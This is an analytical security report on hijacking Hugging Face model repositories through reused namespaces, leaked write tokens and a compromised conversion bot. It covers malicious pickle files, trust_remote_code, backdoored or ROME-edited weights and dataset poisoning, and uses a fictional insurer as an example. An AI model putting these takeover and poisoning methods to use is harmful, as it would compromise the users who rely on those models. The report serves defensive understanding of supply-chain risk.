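# Hijacking trusted model repositories through namespace reuse and leaked write tokens

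## How model names and access tokens work on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the most widely used hub, a website where people publish AI models for others to download. Its *Hub documentation* lists more than 2 million models. Programs do much of the downloading. A developer writes a model's name into the code once, and the program then fetches whatever the hub serves under that name. To get a malicious model onto other people's machines, an attacker can imitate a model's name or take control of it.

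An imitation of a trusted repository works only if someone mistakes it for the original. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin uploaded a doctored copy of a language model by the research group EleutherAI under the organization name "EleuterAI", without the "h". They saw no danger to the real name, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to it. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a later imitation, a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that was posted under an unrelated account and installed data-stealing malware on Windows machines. The copy showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer thought the figure was probably inflated.

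In a takeover, even a user who spells the name correctly receives the attacker's files. An attacker can register a name that its owner gave up but other people's software still uses. An attacker can also use an access token that its holder has exposed. An access token is a secret string that lets a program act on the hub as a particular user. Both methods use the hub's normal functions and don't require breaking into Hugging Face.

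### From a name to running code

Suppose that a fictional insurer, Harrow Mutual, sorts its claims with a model from a small, also fictional, research group, OldMillLab. Every night a job on the insurer's server loads the model OldMillLab/claim-sorter, reads the day's claims and marks each one for payment or human review. The programmer who wrote the job copied the loading line from the model's web page two years ago, and nobody has changed it since. Because the model has an unusual design, the line also turns on an option that lets Python files from the lab's repository run on the insurer's server.

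The part of the name before the slash is the namespace, which belongs to a user or an organization. The part after it names one repository inside that namespace. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, point out that no two accounts can hold the same namespace at the same time. The namespace is separate from the display name on an organization's profile page, which an administrator can change without affecting any model's address.

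Each model name refers to a Git repository. Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code, records each saved change to a folder as a commit and gives it a hash, a long identifier computed from the files and their history. A model repository holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), configuration files and sometimes code. Its current state is the newest commit on a branch usually named "main".

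When the insurer's job starts, Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, sends the name to the hub. The hub looks up the repository that holds that name at that moment. The loading line gives no version, so the library takes the latest commit on the main branch, the default according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. It downloads the files it needs into a local folder named after the commit's identifier and records which commit "main" pointed to. Then it builds the model from the configuration, reads the weights into memory and, since the option is on, runs the lab's Python files. The next night it checks whether "main" has moved, and if so fetches the newer commit.

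The library never checks whether OldMillLab still has the same owner as the night before. The insurer has specified only the name.

A developer can also choose which version of a model to load by setting the loading call's "revision" parameter to a branch, a tag (a label for a release, such as "v1.0") or the full identifier of one commit. Anyone with write access can add commits to a branch, or delete a tag and recreate it on another commit. But a commit identifier depends on the commit's contents, so in practice nobody can make it point to different files. If Harrow Mutual had specified one, the job would either have received exactly the files its programmer chose or stopped with an error. Hugging Face recommends this practice, called pinning, for that reason, according to Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*.

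### Renamed, transferred and deleted accounts

Owners sometimes rename or move repositories, for example when labs merge, a student moves a model from a personal account to an employer's, or a company changes its name. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a member with write rights can rename a repository within an organization, but moving one to another organization requires administrator rights in the source organization and at least write rights in the destination. Users cannot transfer a repository directly to another user.

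After such a move, thousands of lines of other people's code may still contain the old name. To keep that code working, the hub redirects requests for the old name. The server returns HTTP status code 307 and the new address, and the client goes there without involving the user. Saraf and Balassiano found that this happens across the website, the programming interfaces and the common software libraries. If OldMillLab transferred claim-sorter to a larger institute, the insurer's job would still request OldMillLab/claim-sorter and receive the right model, so nobody at Harrow Mutual would have a reason to update the name in the code.

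The effects of renaming a whole account are less clear. Legit Security, which sells software-security tools, renamed a test account and found that the hub redirected requests to the new name, but that anyone could register the old one. A contributor to *How to change your username*, a July 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, found a written promise of redirects in the company's documentation for a single renamed or transferred repository, but none for an entire organization. The contributor, who is not on the staff, also pointed to a case from 2022 in which an old name still worked in a browser and in Git but failed in the Transformers loading call; developers merged a fix for a related fault that August. A redirect that works on the web page is therefore weak evidence about what a program will receive.

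If OldMillLab deletes its account with the model still in it, requests for the model return status code 404, "not found", and the insurer's job fails. A 404 does not prove that the account is gone, because the hub also returns it to outsiders who request a private repository. Saraf and Balassiano found that after an account is deleted, anyone can register its namespace.

A transfer followed by a deletion is especially dangerous because the model's users may get no warning. Suppose OldMillLab transfers its models to the institute and then deletes its old, empty organization. The redirect still works, and the nightly job runs as before. A stranger then registers the namespace OldMillLab and creates a repository in it named claim-sorter. Because a real repository exists at that address again, the hub stops redirecting and serves the stranger's files. Harrow Mutual sees no outage at any stage.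 After a plain deletion, jobs would have failed with error messages until the stranger recreated the repository, and somebody might have asked what had happened to the model.

An attacker can recognize the vulnerable state from outside as easily as a defender can, because a request for the model leads to a different owner and the old owner's page no longer exists.

### What an access token permits

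Namespace reuse gives the attacker an empty address to fill. A stolen token opens a repository that its owner still runs.

Scripts and other programs log in to Hugging Face with tokens instead of passwords. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* defines three types. A read token allows downloads of everything its owner can see, including private repositories. A write token also allows changes to every repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token has only the permissions chosen for it, such as read access to a single model. Only tokens with some write access can be used to take over a repository, though a leaked read token can expose private models and datasets.

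Each Hugging Face access token belongs to a user. Within an organization, a token can do only what both its own permission and its owner's role allow. There are four roles. Members with the read role can only view repositories. Contributors can create repositories and change the ones they created. Members with the write role can create repositories and change, rename or delete any repository in the organization. Administrators can also manage the organization itself.

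So a leaked token can give access to much more than its owner has in mind. If a junior researcher with the write role at OldMillLab creates a write token to upload one experiment, anyone who finds it can change all the lab's models, including claim-sorter, which the researcher may never have worked on. If the researcher also has the write role at a university, the token works there too. If the researcher had only a contributor role in the lab, whoever found the token could change only the researcher's own repositories there.

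Fine-grained tokens can limit this reach, and Hugging Face recommends them for production use. Organizations on its paid Team and Enterprise plans can reject all other token types. However, Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced preset permissions ranging from "Read-Only" to "Full Access", and a fine-grained token with full access is no safer to leak than a write token.

Using a found token takes no special skill, because Git and Hugging Face's Python libraries accept it in place of a password. The attacker can add a commit to the main branch as the lab's staff do, and Harrow Mutual's job will pick it up the next night as an ordinary update. No page redirects or goes missing, and the repository keeps the name, history and download count that made people trust it. The access lasts until someone deletes or refreshes the token.

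### What a hijacker can deliver

Control of the files is only a means. The harm depends on what the victim's software does with them.

One danger is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and whoever creates the file can make those instructions call functions of their choice. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that this code runs while Python reads the file, before anyone gives the model an input. Attackers have used such files to steal credentials and to open reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine that let an outsider run commands on it.

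PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models, saves its files with pickle. It offers a restricted mode, "weights_only", that accepts little besides arrays of numbers and simple values. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware and lists the suspicious modules that a pickle file uses. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such protections work. It reports six previously unknown vulnerabilities in frameworks advertised as loading complete models safely, each of which let a crafted file run arbitrary code. Some of these files were in JSON, a plain text format that many developers assume to be harmless.

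Safetensors, Hugging Face's own format, avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a short header with their names and shapes, with no executable code. According to the security blog Hive Security, PyTorch's restricted mode reduces the risk, while safetensors cannot run code by design. The format protects victims only if their software refuses to load anything else, because whoever controls a repository chooses its file types.

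A file that stores only the numbers doesn't describe how to compute with them. For common designs, that description is already in the Transformers library. For new ones, the model's author ships Python files next to the weights, and the user has to set an option called "trust_remote_code" before the library will run them. Those files then have the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms, so the practice is not rare. One threat they describe is a hijacked account with a good reputation, since people are more willing to turn the option on for a source they trust. Harrow Mutual turned it on two years ago for OldMillLab's legitimate code. The setting is still on, so the library will also run any Python files later published under the same name, and storing the weights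 in safetensors doesn't prevent this.

The remaining payload contains no code. An attacker can alter the weights so that the model behaves normally on most inputs and badly on chosen ones. Huynh and Hardouin used ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a trained language model, to make a model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hate speech, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is weaker evidence that such edits are hard to detect than it seems, because nobody would expect a hate speech test to reveal a false claim about the Moon. It does show that a model can score well on a standard benchmark despite an edit that the benchmark's questions don't cover. In a related attack, called a backdoor, a particular pattern in the input triggers the bad behavior. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source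 AI* describes such backdoors as nearly invisible to code review and to automated analysis of the files.

Safetensors does not protect against this, because the harmful content is in the model's weights, and a scanner that searched the file for hidden code would find none. A tampered claim-sorting model could approve every claim that contains a certain phrase and treat all others as before.

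## The takeover of Sberbank's old name in 2023

Years before anyone tried the method on Hugging Face, programmers knew from GitHub, the largest source code hosting site, that reused names were dangerous. GitHub also puts the owner's name before the repository's name in each address, and a lot of software fetches code from those addresses automatically.

In February 2018 the developer Jim Teeuwen deleted his GitHub account, and with it go-bindata, which broke many projects in the Go programming language that relied on the tool. Someone with a broken project registered the empty account name and put a copy of the tool there, which made the old address work again. The Register's *You can resurrect any deleted GitHub account name* (2018) quotes a friend who said the person just wanted to go home without trouble from a supervisor. In Donat Studios' *GitHub Shouldn't Allow Username Reuse* (2018),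 the programmer Jesse Donat objected that a malicious stranger could have done the same and that users might not have noticed for a while. Donat wanted GitHub to ban any reuse of deleted names.

### GitHub's rule for popular names

GitHub partly addressed this two months later. According to its *New tools for open source maintainers* (2018), GitHub retires the name of any open-source project cloned (copied in full to a user's machine) more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. GitHub retires only the combination of owner and repository name, so a stranger can still register the old account name but cannot create a repository with the retired name under it. Donat called this a "decent half step". GitHub's *Username reference* shows that the rule now also covers code that other projects run through GitHub Actions, the site's automation service.

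Less popular projects have no such protection. GitHub's *Username changes* warns owners that anyone can claim their former username. If the new holder creates a repository with the same name as one of theirs, it will override the redirect. Security researchers call this kind of takeover repojacking.

Old names were still being taken over in July 2025, when someone recreated the former address of a plugin for Discourse, a program for running online forums. The plugin's publisher had changed its name from Discoursehosting to Communiteq in 2019, and GitHub had redirected the old address to the new one for six years. After the takeover, forums that still used the old address loaded a stranger's code. *Plugin repository hijacked*, a thread on Discourse's support forum, describes the code as an unrelated proof of concept that wasn't malicious. In *Third-party plugin repository hijacked*, w3shi,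 the person responsible, apologized and said the aim had been to highlight a security issue. Communiteq suspected that GitHub's protection had stopped working. But the plugin may never have qualified for it, because GitHub counts clones only in the week before a rename, while other people can keep using the old name for years.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives an idea of how common such leftovers are among links to servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Behind working links, it found 304 renamed GitHub accounts whose old names attackers could reclaim. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 led to accounts that anyone could register again. The researchers checked whether the account names were free, but GitHub also retires individual repository names, so some attackers might have been able to register the account but not recreate the repository.

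The rule has also failed for popular projects. GitHub blocked people from creating a repository under a retired name, but a repository can also take on that name in other ways, such as when its owner renames their account. Checkmarx, a software-security company, found the first such gap in November 2021 and reported it within a week. GitHub announced a fix in March 2022. In May, Checkmarx discovered that the fix didn't work, and less than two weeks later someone used the gap to attack real packages, according to Checkmarx's *GitHub RepoJacking Weakness Exploited in the Wild by Attackers*.

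The hijacked package was phpass, written for the programming language PHP. Packagist, the main PHP package index, copied new releases from GitHub automatically, so whoever controlled the GitHub name could reach phpass's users. The altered code collected passwords and access keys from their machines. A security researcher then claimed responsibility and published the method. In *Attacking the Software Supply Chain with a Simple Rename*, Checkmarx suspected the same technique in the hijack of ctx, a Python package that the same person attacked. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a catalog of attack methods, instead says the attacker reset the ctx maintainer's password through an expired email domain. Of the two hijacks, therefore, only phpass's counts as a failure of GitHub's retirement rule.

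GitHub closed that gap and then three more, two found by Checkmarx and one by the independent researcher Joren Vrancken. It fixed the last in September 2023. According to Checkmarx's *Persistent Threat*, more than 4,000 packages still depended on the old names of renamed accounts then and would be at risk again if anyone found a fifth way around the rule. Checkmarx also complained that users cannot see whether GitHub protects a particular name.

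GitHub considers a large attack of this kind unlikely. In GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024), Kevin Backhouse of its security team argues that retirement leaves attackers only the less used projects, and that most software reaches developers through package managers. Package managers such as npm and PyPI accept a new version only from someone who logs in as the package's maintainer, so an attacker who takes over the GitHub name still can't publish there. This second argument is a good one for ordinary software but not for AI models, because programs usually load them directly from the hub.

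### Legit Security's search for old names

In October 2023, a month after GitHub's latest fix, Legit Security published a study of the same attack on Hugging Face, calling the attack "AIJacking". The researchers first tested their own renamed account and found that its old name was available. The study's first version, preserved in Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform*, included a video of the researchers taking over an existing model and inserting malicious code.

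To find real accounts in the same condition, the researchers needed a list of models' former names. Hugging Face offers no public archive of these, so they used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to look up Hugging Face's list of models as it had appeared on several dates. The site had changed its design more than once since the list began in 2020, and they had to adapt their extraction program to each version.

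Then they sent the live site a request for each model they had collected. If the site redirected a request, they checked whether the owner had renamed the account. An owner can also cause a redirect by moving one model elsewhere and keeping the account, and then nobody else can register the account's name.

The search found "tens of accounts" that Legit Security considered vulnerable. The study gives neither an exact number nor the number of names the researchers started with, so readers cannot calculate what share of publishers were vulnerable. The researchers suspected that the true total was much higher, since the Wayback Machine had not saved every page. The search would also have missed any model that appeared and was renamed between two of the sampled dates. It did not look for accounts that their owners had deleted along with their models, because requests for those return an error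 instead of a redirect.

However, an old name is not necessarily vulnerable just because its publisher changed it. Hugging Face already blocked some old names. The study describes the researchers trying to register the old name of one real publisher, but it doesn't say that they tried every old name they found.

### From "sberbank-ai" to "ai-forever"

That publisher had released its models as "sberbank-ai", after Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and later renamed its account "ai-forever". Its models include ruGPT-3, a family of Russian text generators. When Legit Security looked, the renamed account's models had more than 250,000 downloads. The old name was available, and the researchers registered it.

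An attacker who held the name would only have needed to recreate the models' old repositories, such as "rugpt3large_based_on_gpt2". Legit Security reports taking the name, but not publishing any files under it.

The researchers told Hugging Face about the problem and recommended a retirement rule like GitHub's. Their accounts of its response differ. According to the study's first version, Hugging Face "disagreed", and its protection was a blocklist to which staff manually added popular names. In the current version, Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular namespaces. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, said in The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* that Hugging Face had described automatically retiring the old names of its most popular models and datasets, which left the less popular ones to be handled manually. A Hugging Face spokesperson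 declined to comment to The Information, so all of these accounts come from Legit Security.

The accounts agree that Hugging Face added "sberbank-ai" to its blocklist by hand because of the report. So either Hugging Face had no automatic blocking rule in 2023, or the rule missed a publisher with a quarter of a million downloads. It could have missed the publisher if Hugging Face measured popularity at the time of the rename, as GitHub does, because the figure could have been much lower then than the one Legit Security saw later. None of the accounts mentions a threshold, so nobody outside the company could check this.

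Legit Security objected that blocking names by hand would not keep up with a fast-growing hub. Hugging Face's official advice to users was pinning. Legit Security heard nothing more from Hugging Face and didn't know whether the company had changed its mechanism. In 2025 Unit 42 found that anyone could still register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

### How many people the attack could have reached

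Legit Security wrote that AIJacking could affect tens of thousands of developers and researchers. The Information, citing Caspi, reported that Legit Security had proved that attackers could quickly corrupt "hundreds of thousands of developer apps" that relied on the ai-forever models. But the study includes no count of developers or apps. Its only figure of that size is the 250,000 downloads, which were apparently mistaken for apps at some point between the research and the article.

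The two are very different quantities. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts a download whenever a program requests certain files, usually a model's small configuration file. A request for information about the file counts even if the program doesn't fetch the file itself. Hugging Face also counts repeated downloads by the same user. A job like Harrow Mutual's, which contacts the hub once a night, could therefore add 365 downloads a year without fetching a new version.

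A bigger problem with the 250,000 figure is that it counts downloads of the models in the renamed account, and anyone who requested them as "ai-forever" was in no danger from a stranger who held "sberbank-ai". Only requests under the old name matter, and the study gives no figure for those. If they made up a tenth of the total and all came from nightly jobs that had run for a year, there would be about 70 such jobs. The real number could be far higher or lower.

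Legit Security had no good way to find out. Hugging Face can export request logs that include redirects, but only to paying publishers and only for their own models. The researchers could have put repositories at the old addresses and counted the requests, but this would have broken the redirect for everyone who still depended on it.

Still, some people probably did use the old name, because the publisher's own instructions for ruGPT-3 use it. ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, has a copy of the introductory page of ai-forever's code repository on GitHub. The sample code on that page loads the models from "sberbank-ai", although the GitHub account already has the new name. When ecosyste.ms last updated its record, nobody had changed the repository for over three years, and more than 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. Anyone who runs the sample code today still requests a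 model from Hugging Face under the name that Legit Security registered, and depends on the company to keep that name blocked.

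## The 1,681 exposed tokens found in November 2023

A month after Legit Security published its study, another security company searched for exposed Hugging Face access tokens. It could give exact counts because Hugging Face reports a token's permissions to whoever holds the token. Legit Security, in contrast, could not tell how many old names on the site a stranger could register.

Lasso Security, a startup specializing in security for AI systems, found the tokens. Its researcher Bar Lanyado published the results in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (2023). Some of the tokens would have let a stranger change the repositories of Llama 2, Meta's widely used language model.

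### Searching public code

A developer who wants a program to log in to Hugging Face automatically can type the token straight into the code, which is called hard-coding. It is an easy habit to pick up, and the sample code in Hugging Face's documentation has a placeholder for the token in that spot. Suppose a researcher at OldMillLab writes a script to upload new versions of claim-sorter and puts a write token in its first lines. If the researcher posts the script on GitHub a year later so that others can reproduce the lab's results, anyone who opens the file can read the token.

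Hugging Face tokens have a recognizable format, so an ordinary text search can find them. Lasso searched public repositories using GitHub's and Hugging Face's search functions. One GitHub search matched about 2,400 results, but the site showed only the first 100, so the researchers split it into many narrower searches, each with few enough results to read in full. Hugging Face's search was less precise and returned text that only resembled their queries, so they had to adjust the queries and scan again.

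The real number of exposed tokens was probably higher than 1,681. Lanyado writes that the researchers found all of the tokens on both sites, but this can only mean all those that the search functions could return. The study doesn't describe a search of older commits, where a token remains readable after someone deletes it from the current file. It also didn't cover other sites where people post code.

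A string that looks like a token may no longer work, because its owner may have revoked it, so the researchers tested each one by sending the hub a "whoami" request. For a valid token, the hub returned the owner's username and email address, the token's permission, and the organizations the owner belonged to, with the owner's permissions in each. The researchers then listed every model and dataset, public or private, that each owner could access.

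An attacker could have used the same request to find the few valuable tokens among more than a thousand, without changing anything a victim might notice. Lasso used the email addresses to warn the owners.

### What the numbers count

Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which together gave it access to the accounts of 723 organizations. Of the users' tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 with write permission to organizations. So about 39% of the valid tokens could be used to change something on the hub, and fewer than 5% to change what an organization published. The other 578 write tokens presumably reached only their owners' personal repositories. Some individuals publish popular models too, but Lanyado doesn't break these tokens down further.

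The figure of 723 counts organizations, while the others count tokens. Because one token can give access to several organizations and several tokens can give access to the same one, the 77 tokens could have exposed more or fewer than 77 organizations to tampering. The study doesn't report how many were exposed in this way, and access to many of the 723 may have been read-only. CloudTweaks (2023), in an article that first appeared in VentureBeat, put the number of organizations that relied on Hugging Face at more than 50,000. If that is right, Lasso had some access to at most 1.4% of them.

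Several press reports confused the number of tokens with the number of organizations, an easy mistake because Lanyado introduces the 655 tokens with the words "among these accounts" directly after the 723 organizations. According to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*, 655 organizations' tokens had write permissions. BankInfoSecurity's *API Flaws Put AI Models at Risk of Data Poisoning* (2023) attributes write permissions to the "vast majority" of the 723 accounts, which makes sense only if the 655 are a subset of the 723. A later article, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, mentions access to more than 600 organizations' accounts. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* avoids the error by quoting Lanyado's sentence in full.

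The mistake greatly exaggerates the danger. TechTarget's readers would conclude that a stranger could have tampered with the models of about 650 organizations, but only 77 of the tokens gave write permission to any organization.

Other totals also differ slightly. *Meta AI Models' Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach*, an unsigned rewrite of another outlet's report, gives 722 organizations instead of 723. It also reports that the researchers found 1,976 tokens, a figure missing from Lanyado's study, and that 1,681 of them were valid. If that is right, about 85% of the tokens found in public code still worked.

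The same article places 1,326 tokens on GitHub and 370 on Hugging Face. These add up to 1,696, which is 15 more than the total of 1,681. Perhaps 15 tokens appeared on both sites, though the article doesn't explain the difference. Nearly four in five of the exposures were on GitHub, which Hugging Face does not run.

### Write access to Llama 2, Pythia and Bloom

Lanyado reports full read and write access to three organizations whose models had millions of downloads: Meta, which publishes its Llama models under the name meta-llama; EleutherAI, which publishes the Pythia language models; and the BigScience Workshop, a large research collaboration that published the multilingual language model Bloom. Lanyado also lists Hugging Face's own repositories among the key findings, but omits them from the later passage on write access.

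A leaked write token lets an outsider upload models under an organization's real name. Huynh and Hardouin, who had imitated EleutherAI's name earlier in 2023, had thought outsiders couldn't use the real one.

An attacker with such a token could have replaced a model's weights with an altered version or uploaded a malicious pickle file. Either would have been more promising than adding malicious Python files, because the Transformers library already contains the code for all three designs and most users had no reason to let Python files from these repositories run. The attacker could also have deleted or renamed the models, which would have been easier to notice but could have broken programs that used them.

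Lasso's researchers tested their access to Meta's account. They searched meta-llama for a model named "test" and found none. They then created an empty repository with that name, and it appeared among Meta's models when they searched again.

The test proved that a stranger could publish under Meta's name, but it did not by itself prove that a stranger could alter Llama 2. A contributor's token would have passed the same test, but under the rules in Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*, it could not change other members' models. Lasso had found such a token for Google. Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that it had contributor privileges, which were enough to create a malicious model and spread it under Google's name.

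The evidence that Llama 2 itself could be changed is the hub's response to the whoami request, which listed the permissions of the token and its owner. This is good evidence because those permissions determine what a token can do. But Lanyado doesn't report changing a file in any existing model. The researchers had a good reason not to, since even a harmless change to Llama 2 would have reached its users.

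An attacker can still do a lot of damage with a contributor's token. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter of 2026 had to post their copy under an account unrelated to OpenAI. With a token for OpenAI like the one exposed for Google, they could have posted it under OpenAI's name. They would still have had to attract victims, because no existing program would have requested the new repository. But users who checked the publisher would have found nothing wrong.

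Lanyado warned that corrupted models could affect millions of users. The study bases this on the models' download counts, which are as poor a measure of the number of people here as they were for ai-forever's models. A malicious replacement would also have reached only people who downloaded the model while the replacement was up and had not pinned an earlier commit.

Much depends on how quickly someone would have noticed. According to CloudTweaks, a breach would have been hard to catch for months or years, but the article gives no evidence. The repository's history shows every commit with its date, and a new weights file in a model as closely watched as Llama 2 might have been removed within a day. But if nightly jobs like Harrow Mutual's start at times spread evenly over 24 hours, even a malicious version that stays up for only six hours reaches a quarter of them.

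### How careful companies came to be exposed

Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that even Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware, with their high levels of security, had not known that these tokens were public. The risks differed, so a headline that lists all four companies together covers everything from replacing a well-known model to reading a private one. The unsigned article reports one token that could write to Meta's Llama repositories and two that could write to Pythia and Bloom, which it wrongly describes as Meta's models too. The Microsoft and VMware tokens were read-only but gave access to private models and datasets.

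Size may partly explain why the companies had exposed tokens. A leaked write token from any one member can put an organization's models at risk. If each member with write access has a 1% chance of accidentally publishing a write token, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five such members and about 40% with 50. The 1% is invented, but the chance rises with the number of members whatever the true figure is.

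### Datasets and private models

The tokens also gave Lasso write access to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. BankInfoSecurity reported these download counts as numbers of users. An attacker who changes the examples in a dataset can influence what models trained on it learn. Security researchers call this training data poisoning.

Poisoned data takes longer to do harm than a poisoned model, but it is harder to undo. If OldMillLab trained claim-sorter on a public collection of old insurance claims, someone with a stolen token could relabel every claim containing a certain phrase as "pay". The existing model wouldn't change, but the next version the lab trained might learn to approve claims with that phrase, and the lab would publish it in good faith from its own account. Restoring the dataset afterwards wouldn't repair that version. Pinning it wouldn't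 protect Harrow Mutual either, because the flaw would be in the files the lab intended to publish.

Lanyado doesn't report altering any of the 14 datasets, so the poisoning, like the replacement of Llama 2, is an inference from the permissions.

Lanyado also writes that the researchers were able to "steal" (his quotation marks) more than 10,000 private models associated with over 2,500 datasets. It is unclear whether the datasets were private as well. The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* counts the datasets among the things Lasso could have taken, while BankInfoSecurity describes them only as linked to the models. CloudTweaks writes that the researchers had the "opportunity" to steal the models, which fits Lanyado's quotation marks better than the reading that they copied all 10,000.

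Reading a private model is theft rather than takeover, since nobody else receives a changed file. The victim loses a model that may have been expensive to train. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, had recently included "Model Theft" among its ten main risks for language models. Lanyado proposed widening the entry to cover datasets.

### Organization tokens that could still read

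Some of the tokens belonged to organizations rather than individual users. Hugging Face had deprecated organization tokens, and the login function in its Python library checked each token's type and stopped with an error if the token belonged to an organization.

According to SecurityWeek, this change came during Lasso's investigation, but Lanyado says Hugging Face had already announced it. The documentation supports Lanyado's account, since Hugging Face's *Login and logout*, which covers an earlier version of the library, already lists the error.

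The check was weak because the library runs on the user's own computer, where anyone can edit it. Lasso's researchers made small changes to the login function so that it accepted organization tokens, and found that the hub rejected writes but still allowed reads. They used an organization token they had found in public code to download one of Microsoft's private models.

So an attacker could have used these old tokens to copy private models, but not to take over a repository. An organization that read about the deprecation and got an error when it tried its old token in the standard library could reasonably have thought the token was no longer a risk.

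After Lasso's report, Hugging Face fixed the software flaw by making the hub reject organization tokens for reading too. Most of the danger, however, came from valid tokens that worked as Hugging Face had designed them to, so readers of BankInfoSecurity's summary, "Hugging Face Fixes Flaw", could wrongly conclude that the fix covered the 1,681 tokens. In 2024 Hugging Face removed organization tokens completely, which it said made activity easier to trace, SecurityWeek reported.

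### Revocations and the call for automatic scanning

Lasso advised all the affected users and organizations to revoke their tokens and delete them from their code. Revocation matters more because a token that is only deleted still works for anyone who copied it or finds it in an older commit. Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many others did both on the day they received the report.

Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated all the tokens Lasso detected. It pointed out that users had posted the tokens themselves and advised them not to publish tokens on any code hosting site. It promised more precise permissions for companies' tokens and better detection of malicious behavior, and said it was working with GitHub and others to keep valid tokens out of public repositories.

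Lanyado agreed that developers should not hard-code tokens but thought the hub was also responsible. Hugging Face and similar platforms "aren't taking active actions" to secure tokens that their users expose, according to the study. Lasso wanted Hugging Face to scan public code constantly and either revoke any token it found or notify the owner. GitHub already revoked its own tokens when someone pushed them to a public repository.

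Lasso had the better argument. Telling people not to publish tokens doesn't help those who have already published one without noticing, and if the 85% figure is right, most of the people whose tokens Lasso found had not noticed or had not acted. Hugging Face can check whether any string is a live token and revoke it within moments. But scanning only its own site would have caught about a fifth of the tokens in this study. To find the rest, it needed to search GitHub, as Lasso had done, or get GitHub to report tokens as they appeared.

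Neither Lanyado nor Hugging Face, in its statement to TechTarget, says whether anyone else had used the tokens before Lasso found them. Lasso did its search within a single month using public search functions, so others could have done the same. Lanyado also doesn't say how long the tokens had been public.

Later cases show that the quick response in 2023 depended on someone acting on the warning. Tenable (2025), a security company, reported that the code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source AI project, contained a hard-coded token with privileged access to three Hugging Face organizations. The maintainers had not responded at the time of the report, and Tenable advised people to treat everything those organizations published as untrusted. Hugging Face now scans for secrets, but *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found that many hard-coded tokens in apps on its site still escape detection.

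## Tokens exposed by Hugging Face's own services in 2024

A token can leak from Hugging Face's own services even if its owner never publishes it, and scanning public code doesn't prevent this. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an outsider could steal the token of a bot that Hugging Face ran to make models safer. In May, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder might have read tokens that users had stored for their hosted apps.

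### A converter that ran its users' models

The bot belongs to a Space (an app hosted on Hugging Face) that converts models from PyTorch's pickle-based files to safetensors. A user enters a model's name, and the Space downloads the PyTorch file, loads it, saves the weights in the new format and proposes adding the result to the model's repository. For a public model, the user needs no token and doesn't have to be the owner.

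The service was vulnerable because it had to load a pickle file, and so run any code in it, before converting the file. The conversion script did not turn on PyTorch's restricted mode, which would have blocked most such code. An attacker could therefore run code on the service by uploading a crafted model and requesting its conversion.

Hugging Face had known about the flaw in the script for months. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, described this attack in May 2023. The auditors didn't know whether the hub ran the script, so they left the severity "undetermined". They recommended adding a warning in the short term and either using the restricted mode or removing the script in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved.

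That assessment was too generous, because a warning can help someone who runs the script on their own computer, but the hosted service loaded strangers' files without anyone reading the warning. The service was already in use at the time of the audit. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) dates its first recorded conversion to November 2022.

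HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the researchers turned the flaw into a working attack. They first ran a copy of the service locally and gave it a version of AlexNet, an image-recognition model, with added code that only printed "hi". The code ran, but the conversion failed because the script rejects a new file whose size differs from the original's by more than 1%. Since the model's code ran before this check, the researchers could use that code to disable it. They then submitted a model to Hugging Face's live service, and the bot opened a proposal as usual. In another test, code in their model made the live service contact a server they controlled.

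The script kept the bot's token in an environment variable, a setting that any code running in the same program can read. HiddenLayer did not take the token, but concluded that an attacker could read it and send it out. This inference is strong because the researchers had already run code on the service and sent a request from it.

HiddenLayer had weaker evidence that an attacker could stay in the service and tamper with other people's conversions. In a Space they built to resemble the converter, they replaced one of the app's functions and found the replacement still there after they refreshed the page. But refreshing a page doesn't normally restart the program behind it, so the test shows only that a change can last while the program keeps running. That might be long enough to affect many conversions. HiddenLayer doesn't report whether the change would survive a restart.

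### Proposing a change and making one

The bot suggests its changes through pull requests, which people with write access to the repository can merge, reject or ignore. The main branch doesn't change until one of them merges the pull request.

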